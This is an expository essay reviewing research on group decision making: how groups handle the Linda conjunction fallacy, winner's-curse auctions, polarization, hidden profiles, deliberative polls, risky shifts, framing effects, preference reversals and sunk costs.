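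A shared belief can also favor a wrong answer. Kahneman and Tversky described a woman named Linda, who is single and outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about social justice. They asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. As Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) recount in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, 85% of people chose the second description. It cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. People seem to make this mistake, called the conjunction error, because the longer description sounds more like Linda.

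Tindale, Sheffey and Filkins (1990) tested people individually for this error and then put them in groups of four. Kerr and colleagues reproduce the resulting decision scheme.

| Members who were right beforehand | Groups that committed the error | Groups that avoided it | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 37% | 63% | 16 |
| Three | 58% | 42% | 65 |
| Two | 69% | 31% | 166 |
| One | 73% | 27% | 189 |
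| None | 90% | 10% | 131 |

The wrong answer was more persuasive than the right one. A single member who was wrong prevailed over three who were right 58% of the time, while a single member who was right prevailed over three who were wrong only 27% of the time. Across all 567 cases, members erred about 66% of the time beforehand and groups about 73%, but these totals alone can't establish the difference in persuasiveness, because a majority rule with ties split evenly would have produced an error rate of 71%.

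Groups whose members had all been right still erred 37% of the time, which is odd, though there were only 16 such cases. Some of these members may have given the right answer without knowing the rule behind it, which would have left them without an argument once the group started discussing how well each description fit.

Charness and colleagues found that people made fewer errors on the Linda problem when they could discuss it first. They gave the problem to 361 students, some of whom could talk in pairs or trios before each wrote down an answer. With no reward for a correct answer, the error rate was 58% among people working alone, 48% in pairs and 26% in trios. When a correct answer earned $4, the rates were 33%, 13% and 10%. The drop is large, but the unpaid trios contained only 39 students, which means only 13 independent conversations.

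Payment cannot explain why the two experiments disagree, because talking reduced the error even when participants were not paid. The difference in procedure might explain it, since Tindale's groups had to agree on a joint answer and these students did not. The wording of the problems could also matter. When Charness and colleagues deleted the word "single" from Linda's description, the error rate among unpaid individuals fell to 36%. They also cite the economist Colin Camerer's suggestion that some people take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. If he is right, discussion reduces the error partly by correcting a misreading of the question.

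Believable conclusions may mislead groups in a similar way. Massolo and colleagues asked 239 Argentinian students whether conclusions followed logically from their premises. Groups of three to five judged valid arguments better than individuals did (81% correct against 68%), but they did worse on invalid arguments with believable conclusions (about 50% against 61%). Voting alone had made large nominal groups worse on this kind of problem. The evidence that the groups in this study did worse is weak, however, because the statistical test counted all 120 group members separately although each group gave one answer. If the test had counted the roughly 30 groups instead, the difference would probably not have been significant.

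### Why economists tend to rate groups more highly

Psychologists have mostly reported mixed results, but economists tend to find that groups come closer to standard theory than individuals do. Kugler, Kausel and Kocher (2012), in *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?*, reviewed 25 years of experiments on games, in which each side's outcome depends on what the other does. They concluded that groups behave more rationally and more selfishly than individuals, which is closer to what game theory assumes. Charness and Sutter reached a similar conclusion the same year.

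Demonstrability explains some of this. In the ultimatum game, one side proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other side refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer. Cox and Hayne, in *Barking Up the Right Tree*, cite work suggesting that this argument settled the decision in groups once a member made it.

But selfishness is an assumption about what people want, so a more selfish group has not necessarily corrected a mistake. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. A person who values fairness can cooperate without making an error. Groups defect more often than individuals, and Kugler and colleagues report several explanations, including that members support one another's greed, that they expect the other group to be greedy,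 and that a joint decision hides who was responsible. None of these explanations requires a correct member to persuade the others.

Kugler and colleagues also found mixed results for decisions that don't involve an opponent. In one study they cite, investment clubs were more likely than individuals to favor stocks that came with a good reason to buy them, although such reasons did not improve returns.

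Auctions are a harder test because the right strategy is difficult to see. Suppose several companies bid for an oil field that is worth the same to all of them, and each has its own estimate of the value. Even if the estimates are correct on average, the highest one is probably too high, and the company that made it tends to win. Economists call the resulting losses the winner's curse.

Cox and Hayne ran such auctions with individuals and with groups of five. Estimates could be off by up to 1,800 experimental dollars in either direction, with every error equally likely. When *N* bidders have one estimate each, the highest estimate is too high by 1,800 × (*N* − 1)/(*N* + 1) on average, so bidders should subtract at least 900 from their estimates if there are three of them and 1,350 if there are seven. By the third day of practice, when individuals or groups with one estimate won, the amount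 they had subtracted did not differ reliably from this minimum.

Bidders with five estimates did worse. Winning groups subtracted too little from their estimates in both the smaller and the larger markets, while winning individuals did so only in the larger ones. Cox and Hayne call this a "curse of information" and conclude that it was worse for groups.

The groups' earnings look somewhat better. At the experiment's exchange rates, groups with one estimate earned about 5,060 experimental dollars in three-bidder markets, compared with 3,530 for individuals. In seven-bidder markets, groups earned 2,110 and individuals 1,410. With five estimates, groups earned less than individuals in three-bidder markets (2,560 compared with 3,420) and about the same in seven-bidder markets (1,050 compared with 1,070). These averages leave out bidders who went bankrupt. They suggest that groups of five people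 used a single estimate better than individuals did, but had no such advantage when given five estimates.

The correct rule for bidding from five estimates is provable but hard to demonstrate. A bidder should start from the midpoint between the highest and lowest estimates and subtract less the further apart they are. Each estimate can be off by at most 1,800, so if two estimates are 3,600 apart, one must be 1,800 too high and the other 1,800 too low, and the midpoint is exactly right. The rule sounds backward because disagreement usually signals uncertainty. Many groups just averaged their estimates.

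Groups can improve at bidding even when no member can prove the right answer to the others. *When Do Groups Perform Better than Individuals?* reports that groups bidding to take over a company greatly reduced the winner's curse, mostly through learning and through pressure on members in the minority. When members disagreed, groups tended to adopt the majority's proposal rather than the best one, and they did worse than the "truth wins" benchmark, under which a group succeeds if any member has the right answer.

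Part of the disagreement between psychologists and economists comes from the choice of baseline. Charness and colleagues note that psychologists usually find that teams fall well short of truth wins, while some economists have found teams that match or beat it. Their own data could support either field's view. Paid trios made the Linda error 10% of the time, much lower than the 33% rate for individuals but higher than the 4% predicted by truth wins.

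Demonstrability can explain the rest only if researchers measure it before they see how groups perform. Otherwise they can call any task demonstrable when groups do well on it and judgmental when groups do badly. To measure it, they could show the correct argument to people who had answered wrongly and count how many accept it, much as Wright and colleagues did when they gave individuals written arguments. They would need to do the same with the best argument for the wrong answer, because on problems like Linda's it may persuade more people.

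## How discussion pushes groups further in their initial direction

Many decisions, such as how much risk to take, have no answer that one member can prove correct to the others. Discussion still changes people's minds about them, and it tends to move a group further in the direction its members already leaned. Psychologists call this group polarization. Despite the name, the members usually end up closer together, around a more extreme average than before.

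Researchers first mistook the effect for a preference for risk. In 1961 James Stoner, a graduate student at MIT, tested the common belief that groups are more cautious than individuals. He used "choice dilemmas", stories about someone deciding between a safe option and a risky but more attractive one, and asked people for the lowest chance of success at which they would recommend the risk. In a later example, a writer with a steady income from westerns considers attempting a serious novel. Someone who would advise her to try with a 3 in 10 chance of success accepts more risk than someone who requires 7 in 10. Participants answered alone, then discussed each story and agreed on a joint answer. The groups usually accepted lower odds than their members had on average, and other researchers found the same "risky shift" in about a dozen countries.

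Other stories had the opposite effect. In one, a father of two with a low-paying job and no savings considers selling his life insurance to buy shares in a little-known company. Groups that discussed him became more cautious. Before the discussion, people had given more cautious advice to the father than to the writer, so discussion seemed to strengthen their initial leaning.

Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni generalized this in 1969 by studying opinions unrelated to risk. French students who liked President de Gaulle liked him more after discussing him, and their dislike of Americans also grew. Brauer, Judd and Gliner report in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (1995) that more than 200 studies had found polarization in groups whose members all leaned the same way.

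### Changed minds and changed decisions

A group's decision can be more extreme than its members' average even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose five people would recommend taking a risk if its chance of success were at least 3, 3, 3, 5 and 8 in 10, respectively. Their average is 4.4, but if the group follows its majority, it settles on 3, and discussion appears to have made it bolder.

This effect of majority rule usually shifts decisions in the same direction as polarization. When most members are near one end of a scale, anyone far from them must be toward the other end. These dissenters pull the average opinion toward the middle but do not affect the majority's choice.

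Researchers can separate the two effects by asking members for their private opinions again after the discussion. A change in the average of those opinions is group polarization in the strict sense. A choice shift is the gap between the group's decision and its members' earlier choices. Researchers can check whether majority rule explains a choice shift by comparing the decision with the members' median, the middle answer when the answers are put in order. In the example the median is 3, so the shift disappears under this comparison.

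Some choice shifts remain under this comparison. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied more than 500 mock juries and found that their dollar awards were systematically higher than the median award jurors had favored beforehand. They suggest that arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. Ratings of how severe a punishment should be showed ordinary polarization, with high ratings rising and low ratings falling. Deliberation also made the already erratic dollar awards more unpredictable.

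### Why members' opinions move

According to persuasive-arguments theory, which Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed in the 1970s, people polarize because they learn new reasons for what they already think. Suppose there are six arguments for building a road and three against. Each of three residents knows two arguments in favor and one against, with no overlap between residents. Each starts with one more argument for the road than against it. If they tell one another everything, each ends up with three more. If they had all known the same three arguments, they would have learned nothing from talking, and the theory predicts no shift.

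Burnstein and Vinokur isolated this process by giving people new arguments without revealing what the other members thought. Opinions still became more extreme.

The main rival theory is social comparison. Many people like to see themselves as somewhat better than average on traits they admire, such as boldness or generosity. When they learn that others are as bold as they are, they move further to stay ahead. Brauer and colleagues cite experiments by Baron and Roper (1976) and Myers (1978) in which people polarized after seeing the average or the spread of others' answers, with no discussion.

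Learning other people's answers doesn't always polarize a group. In a 1936 experiment by Muzafer Sherif, people who said aloud how far a point of light had moved converged on estimates in the middle. Macmillan's *Group Decision Making*, a textbook chapter, attributes the difference to the lack of discussion, but Baron and Roper's participants polarized without any discussion. A better explanation may be that people usually have no reason to admire a large or a small estimate of the distance.

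The two theories make opposite predictions about evenly divided groups. If members compare themselves mainly with their own side, the two camps should move apart. If they learn from arguments, the gap should shrink, because each camp should hear mostly unfamiliar reasons from the other. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes two experiments with 455 students in which the gap shrank a great deal. The usual polarization also appeared but was much smaller.

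Burnstein and Vinokur argued in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* that arguments alone could explain polarization. Sanders and Baron disagreed, and thought that comparison gave people the motive to shift while arguments made the shift easier. The experiments without discussion cast some doubt on the claim that arguments are enough, although people who see that others favor a risk may start thinking of reasons for it. In a 1986 review, Daniel Isenberg concluded that both processes contribute and that arguments tend to have the larger effect.

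Both theories concern what people learn from others, but people in a discussion also state their own opinions. Brauer and colleagues tested whether repeating an opinion makes it more extreme. They formed 35 groups of four students who agreed on five political issues, such as national health insurance. The students met in pairs 15 times instead of holding an open discussion, and at each meeting both had 30 seconds to give their view on an assigned issue. The schedule varied how often each student spoke about an issue almost independently of how often he or she heard about it.

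Each additional time students stated an opinion, their final opinion was about 0.09 points further from neutral, on a scale where the maximum distance was 14. Speaking six times added about half a point. Hearing from one more person added 0.21 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and hearing one more statement added 0.05, which was not reliably different from zero. Speaking seems to contribute to polarization, but these estimates are too imprecise to show that it matters more than listening.

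Brauer and colleagues think that people who keep stating an opinion increasingly focus on the reasons that support it. The effect also depends on other group members, since in a second experiment it was stronger in groups told to use one another's arguments than in groups told to avoid them.

Group identity is another possible cause. On this view, people adopt the position they think is typical of their group, and they see a more extreme position as typical when it sets them apart from a rival group. The theory's distinctive prediction is that the same people should become more cautious when facing a reckless rival and bolder when facing a timid one. In the Robbers Cave experiment of 1954, boys at a summer camp developed more extreme attitudes toward another group once the experimenters made the groups compete at sports. This fits the theory but doesn't show that identity was the cause, because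 competition also gave the boys new grievances to talk about.

### Hidden profiles

Persuasive-arguments theory assumes that members give one another new information. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed in the 1980s that groups often fail to do this. They studied hidden profiles, in which the members' combined information favors one option but the information every member already has favors another.

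Suppose a committee of four must choose between two job candidates, Dana and Eli. Everyone knows Eli's three strengths. Dana has five, but only one is known to everyone, and each member knows a different one of the other four. Each member therefore sees three strengths in Eli and two in Dana, and prefers Eli. If they pooled what they knew, they would see that Dana has more.

Discussion may not reveal that Dana is the better candidate, even if everyone is honest and willing to change their mind. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any strength they know. A strength known to all four members then has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of coming up, while one known to a single member has a 30% chance. On average, the committee will mention 2.3 of Eli's strengths and 2.0 of Dana's. Each member will leave knowing all three of Eli's strengths and an average of 2.9 of Dana's, so Dana will come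 out slightly behind despite having a majority of the strengths.

Social influence can make matters worse by leading people to withhold information. Sunstein, in *Group Judgments*, gives two reasons for this. People may defer to what others have said because they assume the others know better, or they may fear disapproval. He cites the investigation of the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which found that people had difficulty getting dissenting opinions up through NASA's hierarchy.

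Hidden profiles also help explain how a group can become more confident without learning much. The hiring committee would hear Eli's strengths repeated, and each repetition might feel like confirmation.

### Like-minded groups and mixed groups

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, looked for polarization in political discussions among 63 ordinary citizens from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Small groups from each city discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues, and the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative. The discussions widened the gap between the cities, while members of the same group came to agree more with one another.

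Supporters of deliberative democracy reply that these were poor conditions for deliberation. In a deliberative poll, a format developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, organizers recruit a random sample of the public and randomly assign them to small groups. Participants read balanced briefing materials, hold moderated discussions and question experts with differing views. They answer private questionnaires before and after, and nobody asks them to reach a joint decision.

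Groups in deliberative polls show little polarization. Researchers compared opinions before and after deliberation in 21 polls, most of them in Britain and the United States. Of 2,601 cases, each one group's view on one issue, the group's average moved toward the nearer extreme in only 45%. The typical movement was 0.02 toward the middle on a scale from 0 to 1, even though individual answers changed by an average of 0.2.

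Chance may account for some of the movement toward the middle. A group whose average is barely above the midpoint may be there by luck, in which case its average will tend to fall when its members answer again. But this matters only for groups that start near the middle, and it couldn't hide strong polarization across thousands of cases.

The Colorado experiment used like-minded groups and the deliberative polls used mixed ones, so their results don't contradict each other. The experiments on evenly divided groups would lead one to expect different results. But the polls also provided briefing materials and moderators and didn't require a joint decision, and any of these might have prevented polarization. *Deliberation and polarization* (2023), a review of 80 studies, found that discussion tended to reduce polarization when it followed a deliberative-democracy design and to increase it otherwise.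 Few of the studies could isolate the mechanism responsible.

More recent polls suggest that opinions can change in ways the group's average doesn't show. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analyzed two online polls with thousands of participants in 32 countries, along with control groups who only answered the questionnaires. Opinions in the control groups consistently converged, so a study without a control group could attribute agreement to discussion when it would have developed anyway. Among people who deliberated, disagreement grew on some issues and shrank on others.

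Goyal and colleagues also ranked people from the strongest opponent of a proposal to its strongest supporter and measured how far they kept their places. Deliberation changed the ranking more than answering twice did on 97% of the questions in one poll and 93% in the other. Some supporters became more doubtful and some skeptics more supportive, which a comparison of averages can miss entirely.

In a third poll, with 116 small groups, Goyal and colleagues used a language model to rate what participants said. Groups moved toward the views their members expressed, and moved further when speakers justified those views well. New arguments had no such additional effect. This seems to count against persuasive-arguments theory, which relies on novelty, but the ratings measured whether an argument was new to the conversation, while the theory concerns whether it is new to the listener. The study was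 also observational, so well-justified statements may simply have been more common where people were ready to be persuaded.

### Risk-taking since the choice dilemmas

Stoner's participants gave advice to imaginary people and had nothing to lose. Later researchers asked whether groups also take more risks with real money. *A meta-analysis of whether groups make more risky or more cautious decisions* (2016) combined 126 effect sizes from 33 articles and found an overall shift toward risk. The shift depended on how much members knew about each other's preferences, the country's culture, whether the outcome affected the people deciding, and whether the task encouraged risk or caution.

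Experiments with real payments have produced less consistent results. Lima de Miranda, Detlefsen and Schmidt (2025) note in *Can gender diversity prevent risky choice shifts?* that groups have taken more risk than individuals in investment games, but less in several experiments where people chose between pairs of lotteries or said how much they would pay for one.

Their own experiment, in a student canteen in Kiel, Germany, involved 492 people in 164 groups of three. Each person chose one of six lotteries individually, and each group chose one by consensus. The first lottery guaranteed each person €4, and the others paid a higher or lower amount depending on a coin flip. The fifth paid €8 or €2, and the sixth paid €9 or €1. The average lottery number chosen was 3.58 for groups and 3.48 for individuals, so there was no general shift.

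The result differed by the groups' gender composition. Groups with at least two men chose 0.29 of a step riskier than their members' average, which Lima de Miranda and colleagues report as statistically significant (p = 0.042). Groups with at least two women chose 0.07 of a step more cautiously than their members' average, which was not significant. Measured against the members' median, the male-dominated groups' shift was still toward risk but no longer significant. It was significantly larger than the female-dominated groups' shift when the analysis controlled for members' individual choices.

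The evidence for a risky shift in male-dominated groups is fairly weak. A simple test on the published average and standard deviation for these 79 groups gives a t statistic of about 1.8, a little short of the usual threshold of 2. Lima de Miranda and colleagues also compared the decisions with the group's median and with other rules, such as following the boldest member or a coalition of two. The median came closest overall, and 57% of groups chose it exactly.

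Polarization could explain both the absence of a general shift and the difference between the groups. Individuals' average choice was almost exactly in the middle of the six lotteries, so the sample as a whole had no leaning for discussion to strengthen. Men leaned toward risk, with an average of 3.97, and women toward caution, with 3.02. But if polarization were the explanation, female-dominated groups should have become more cautious, and they barely did. The middle of the list is also an arbitrary line between risk and caution, because the experimenters could have added more risky lotteries or more safe ones.

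### When a more extreme opinion is justified

A group can have good reason to become more extreme after discussion, although Lindell observes that theorists normally regard moderation as the desirable outcome. Suppose three engineers each think it equally likely that a bridge is safe or unsafe. Each then runs a different test, and each test independently raises the probability that the bridge is unsafe to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Under Bayes' theorem, the three results together make the odds 7³ to 3³, or 343 to 27, which is a probability of about 93%. After comparing results, the engineers should all be more worried than any of them was before, and it would be a mistake for them to move back toward 50%.

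If all three had instead read the same test report, their agreement would add no evidence, and the probability should stay at 70%. If they treated one another's opinions as independent confirmation and arrived at 93%, they would be counting the report three times. Most real groups are somewhere in between, because their members have some but not all of their evidence in common.

Whether a shift is justified therefore depends more on its cause than on its size. New and relevant arguments can justify a shift if listeners allow for people's tendency to argue for their own side, but repeated opinions and the wish to be a little bolder than everyone else can't. In a hidden profile, even a thorough discussion of accurate facts can strengthen a mistaken preference, because the facts people mention are a skewed sample of what they know.

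Choices about risk are harder to judge. The students in Kiel knew the odds and the payments, so they had no private evidence about the lotteries to share. Discussion could still have helped them notice that average winnings rose from the first lottery to the fifth. The sixth had the same average as the fifth but a wider spread, so a group that moved from the fifth to the sixth took on more risk for no increase in expected winnings. Even that isn't an error for people who enjoy the gamble, but it would be hard to explain if every member of the group had privately chosen the fifth lottery.

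## Framing effects and preference reversals in groups

People also take more or less risk depending on the wording of the options. The standard demonstration is a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease will kill 600 people unless officials adopt one of two programs. In the gain version, the first program will save 200 people, while the second has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the loss version, 400 people will die under the first program, while the second has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. In the gain version, 72% of people chose the sure program, compared with 22% in the loss version.

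Both versions describe the same two programs, so this is a framing effect, in which describing the same outcomes differently changes people's choices. It violates expected-utility theory whatever value people put on lives. If the utility of 600 survivors is 1 and that of no survivors is 0, the gamble has an expected utility of one-third in both versions, and the sure program has the utility of 200 survivors in both. A person should therefore choose the sure program in both versions if they put that utility above one-third, and the gamble in both if they put it below.

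Kahneman and Tversky explained the switch with prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and become less sensitive as the amounts grow. Suppose that the felt value of a number of lives is its square root. Saving 200 people for sure is then worth 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 8.2. Letting 400 people die for sure feels like a loss of 20, while a two-thirds chance that 600 die feels like a loss of 16.3. The sure program therefore looks better than the gamble when the wording is about saving people and worse when it is about deaths.

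Some of the framing effect may be reasonable. *From individual preference construction to group decisions* (Milch, Weber and colleagues, 2009) cites Craig McKenzie's argument that a speaker's choice of words can reveal what the speaker thinks is important or unusual. Two logically equivalent descriptions can therefore give listeners different information.

A group may still be swayed by framing, even though it takes only one member to point out that saving 200 of 600 people means letting 400 die. Milch and colleagues consider this equivalence highly demonstrable, but it doesn't determine which program the group should choose. Members can accept it and still prefer the program that the wording made attractive.

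### Three early experiments

Neale, Bazerman and colleagues (1986) asked participants to respond to several scenarios alone, including a version of the disease problem, and then to reconsider them in groups with the same wording. The usual framing effect appeared in individual choices and was smaller in group choices. Neale's team suggested that groups concentrate on the relevant issues and disregard details such as wording. However, the groups were seeing each problem for the second time, so the smaller effect might have come partly from thinking again.

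In *Framing Effects and Choice Shifts in Group Decision Making*, Paese, Bieser and Tubbs (1993) used four scenarios and varied whether groups saw the same wording their members had already seen or the opposite wording. According to Milch and colleagues, the results differed between scenarios. On the disease problem, groups that saw the same wording twice showed a stronger framing effect than individuals, at least in the gain version, while groups that saw the opposite wording showed a weaker one.

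This may explain why Kerr and colleagues list the experiment in their summary table as finding no effect of discussion, but count it in their text as evidence that groups are more susceptible. The overall result was mixed. However, the groups that saw the same wording twice are the closest match to Neale's, and they moved in the opposite direction on the disease problem. Repeating the wording therefore can't fully explain the conflict.

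In the third experiment, McGuire, Kiesler and Siegel (1987) found a very weak framing effect in individuals and a strong one in groups of three that met face to face. Other groups discussed the choice through a computer network. Kerr and colleagues report the results according to how the members were split beforehand. In the table below, the first number in each pair is the number of group decisions for the sure option, and the second is the number for the risky one.

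| Members' first choices (sure–risky) | Face to face, gains | Face to face, losses | By computer, gains | By computer, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 1–0 | 2–0 | 4–1 | 3–0 |
| 2–1 | 5–2 | 2–6 | 0–4 | 2–3 |
| 1–2 | 5–1 | 0–2 | 1–3 | 2–3 |
| 0–3 | 1–0 | 0–3 | 1–1 | 0–2 |
| **All decisions** | **12–3** | **4–11** | **6–9** | **7–8** |

In face-to-face groups, a single member could often overturn a majority if the wording favored the option that member supported. When the options were framed as gains, a lone supporter of the sure option prevailed in five of six decisions. When they were framed as losses, a lone supporter of the gamble prevailed in six of eight.

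Majority rule cannot account for this. Before the face-to-face discussions, 49% of members preferred the gamble in the gain version and 47% in the loss version, so individuals showed no framing effect. If every group had followed its majority, 47% of groups would have gambled over gains and 33% over losses, the reverse of a normal framing effect. In fact, 20% of groups gambled over gains and 73% over losses. This looks like another instance of Case 2, in which the biasing information changes the deliberation itself.

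McGuire's team suggested that certain arguments persuade groups the way demonstrably correct answers do. "Take the sure thing" sounds like common sense when the options are gains, as does "at least try to avoid the loss" when they are losses. The wording determines which argument comes to mind. Discussion would then spread a persuasive mistake, as with the Linda problem.

The samples are tiny, though. Kerr and colleagues compared the two wordings separately for each kind of split group and found p-values just under 0.11, which is not statistically significant. Pooling all 23 face-to-face decisions by split groups gives a p-value of about 0.01 on the same one-sided test, provided the decisions were independent. That makes chance a less likely explanation, but a few groups deciding differently would have changed this result.

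The computer groups showed no such pattern. When the options were gains, a lone supporter of the gamble prevailed in all four cases, and one group even chose the gamble after all three members had favored the sure option. Kerr and colleagues think that the network made it harder for members to argue for the answer the wording suggested, in which case poor communication protected these groups from a bad argument. The result may not extend to easier ways of talking online, since groups that meet by web conference often reach similar decisions to groups in one room.

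### What groups say when they decide

Milch and colleagues recruited 34 groups of three people who already knew one another, mostly from student clubs and workplaces around Columbia University. Their version of the disease problem described an outbreak of West Nile virus that would infect 600 students. Some participants chose a program alone before meeting, while others first saw the problem as a group.

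Among individuals, 80% chose the gamble in the loss version and 50% in the gain version, a gap of 30 points. Among groups, 13 of 16 chose it in the loss version and 10 of 18 in the gain version, a gap of 26 points. The gap was statistically significant only for individuals, but this does not show that discussion removed the bias. Milch and colleagues compared the two effects directly and found no reliable difference. Their sample was too small to establish that the effects were equal, since the margin of error on the difference between the two gaps is roughly 40 points in either direction.

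Discussion changed how people explained their choices. Individuals wrote about helping and saving people much more often after reading the gain version, but this difference disappeared when the same people gave reasons as a group. Their choices still differed between the two versions. Groups may therefore stop repeating the wording of a problem but keep the preference it produced.

The groups' written reasons also cast doubt on the idea that framing effects occur because people give extra weight to outcomes that are certain. If that were the reason, thinking about certainty should attract people to a sure gain and repel them from a sure loss. But nine of the 12 groups that mentioned certainty chose the sure program, including three of the four that had read the loss version. Of the 22 groups that did not mention it, 20 gambled. The groups wrote their reasons after deciding, however, so some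 may have mentioned certainty only to justify a choice made on other grounds.

A second task varied the wording of a choice between money now and money later. One version offered groups $65 immediately and asked how much they would need to receive in three months to wait instead. The other offered $75 in three months and asked for the smallest amount they would accept immediately. Milch and colleagues converted the answers into a yearly discount factor, the present value of a dollar due in a year. For example, someone who finds $65 today as good as $80 in three months has a discount factor of (65/80)⁴, about 0.44.

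Groups that had not seen this problem before were more patient when the question was about delaying the money, while individuals were more patient when it was about getting the money sooner. Groups whose members had already answered alone leaned in the same direction as individuals, though not significantly. Answering alone first may therefore carry an individual bias into the group. It made no detectable difference on the virus problem, but in many group experiments members first choose privately, so the results could reflect the effects of both that step and the discussion.

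The way a group reaches its decision may also affect its sensitivity to framing. Curseu, Schruijer and Fodor (2016), in *Decision rules, escalation of commitment and sensitivity to framing in group decision-making*, tested 233 professionals with project management experience. They compared a collaborative rule, under which members decide jointly, with a consultative one, under which one person decides after hearing the others. Groups using the collaborative rule were less sensitive to framing on four tasks with gain and loss versions.

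### Biases that favor war

The broadest test of framing in groups comes from foreign policy research. Political scientists have used psychological biases to explain why leaders choose conflict. Critics have replied that states usually decide through cabinets, committees and advisers, whose individual mistakes might cancel out. Scholars call this the aggregation problem. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, examined it in three large online experiments on biases that make aggressive policies more attractive.

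One decision bias is the willingness to take risks to avoid a loss, as in the loss version of the disease problem. A government that is losing a war might escalate because a small chance of victory seems better than certain defeat.

The intentionality bias is a tendency to think an act was more deliberate the more harm it did. Kertzer gives an everyday example in Harvard's *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn’t just one man making call?* If a stranger brushes past you, you probably think nothing of it, but if the stranger slams into you, you may suspect an attack. Similarly, if sailors die in an accidental collision between ships, a government could be more likely to think it was deliberate and retaliate.

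In reactive devaluation, people think less of a proposal because an opponent made it. A negotiator might reject terms he would have been happy to propose himself, which makes it harder to end a war.

Kertzer and colleagues found that groups were "just as susceptible as individuals" to these biases. Neither a hierarchical structure nor a horizontal one, in which members had equal standing, significantly reduced the bias. Diverse groups were about as biased as more homogeneous ones and slightly more likely to fail to agree.

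The result for diversity makes sense if people of different backgrounds share the same bias. Mixing them helps only when they err in different directions. For example, a committee of hawks and doves might disagree about military spending while they all distrust an enemy's peace offer more than they should.

The similar results for hierarchical and horizontal groups are harder to explain. If the leader of a hierarchical group keeps his or her first opinion, the group will on average be exactly as biased as individuals, because this amounts to the proportional scheme. A horizontal group that follows the majority should be more biased than individuals when opinion is closely divided. The horizontal groups may not have followed a simple majority, or opinion may have been too lopsided for majority rule to enlarge the bias. Discussion could also have removed some of the bias that majority rule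 added.

Kertzer told Harvard that people may become more willing to take risks in the face of losses when they decide together. That would fit the results from McGuire's face-to-face groups and is the opposite of what Neale's team found. Milch and colleagues, citing a 1998 review by Anton Kühberger, describe groups as often, but not always, less susceptible to framing than individuals. The newer experiments were designed to answer this question on a large scale, so they deserve more weight than the few small studies before them. They give little support to the idea that discussion generally protects people from framing.

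The experiments with online groups are less informative about whether groups make better foreign policy. Online groups lack a cabinet's expertise and its responsibility for the consequences, and real governments can take weeks to gather intelligence before deciding. Kertzer suggested that deliberation would probably not have made Russia's leaders less willing to take risks after their setbacks in Ukraine. This is a reasonable extrapolation, but the experiments can't show what a particular government would have done.

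The standards for two of the biases are also open to dispute, so some of the judgments that groups failed to correct may have been partly or wholly justified. The source of a peace proposal can be real evidence about its value, since opponents tend to propose terms that suit them. Severe damage can be evidence of intent if accidents usually cause less harm than attacks. In the framing problem, by contrast, saving 200 people and letting 400 die are the same outcome in different words.

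### When choosing and pricing give different answers

A framing effect occurs when describing the same options differently changes which one people prefer. In a preference reversal, the options and their descriptions stay the same, but people favor different ones depending on how they are asked.

Many people would choose a bet with a 90% chance of winning $10 over one with a 20% chance of winning $50, because they will probably win something, yet put a higher price on the second. Suppose Maria prefers the first bet but values it at $8 and the second at $12. A trader could sell her the second bet for $12, let her swap it for the first, and buy the first back for $8. Each trade matches a preference she has stated, but she ends up with no bet and $4 less than she started with.

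One explanation is that pricing bets and choosing between them direct attention to different features. A price is an amount of money, so people naming one think mainly about the size of the prize. People choosing between bets look for a reason to prefer one, and a good chance of winning provides it.

Kerr and colleagues found two studies, by Mowen and Gentry (1980) and Irwin and Davis (1995), that compared preference reversals in groups and individuals. Groups were more likely than individuals to reverse their preferences between choosing and ranking, but less likely to do so between choosing and matching. In a matching task, people fill in a missing number to make two options equally good.

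The difference could come from how groups combine their members' answers. Groups can easily vote on both choices and rankings, and when opinion is closely divided, majority rule can enlarge a reversal even if discussion changes nobody's mind.

In a matching task, people give numbers, which a group can average. Suppose one safety program saves 50 lives a year and costs $20 million, and a smaller one saves 40 and costs $12 million. People are shown everything except the smaller program's cost, and they state the cost that would make the two programs equally good. Anyone who answers more than $12 million implicitly prefers the smaller program, because it actually costs less than their answer, and anyone who answers less than $12 million implicitly prefers the larger one.

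Three committee members answer $8 million, $13 million and $13 million. When they choose directly, the first two pick the larger program and the third picks the smaller one. The second member's preference has reversed, because an answer of $13 million implies a preference for the smaller program. But the committee is consistent, since its majority picks the larger program and its average answer, $11.3 million, also implies a preference for the larger program.

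Averaging can also create a reversal. If the third member had answered $18 million, the average would have been $13 million, and the committee would have chosen the larger program even though its average implied a preference for the smaller one. Discussion might reduce reversals for a different reason. Members who have to agree on a number must say how much they would spend to save a life, and a colleague can then ask why their earlier choice was different. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare groups that discuss their numbers with nominal groups whose answers are only averaged.

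## Sunk costs and escalating commitment in groups

Choices about failing projects are often choices between losses, because stopping makes a loss certain while continuing offers some chance of avoiding it. They also involve sunk costs, which are money, time or effort that nobody can recover. Suppose a company has spent $8 million on a warehouse that is worthless unfinished and needs another $3 million. The company cannot recover the $8 million whether or not it continues, so it should finish the warehouse only if the building would then be worth more than $3 million. If it would be worth $2 million, finishing it would lose another $1 million. If it would be worth $4 million, the company should finish it, even though the project as a whole will lose $7 million.

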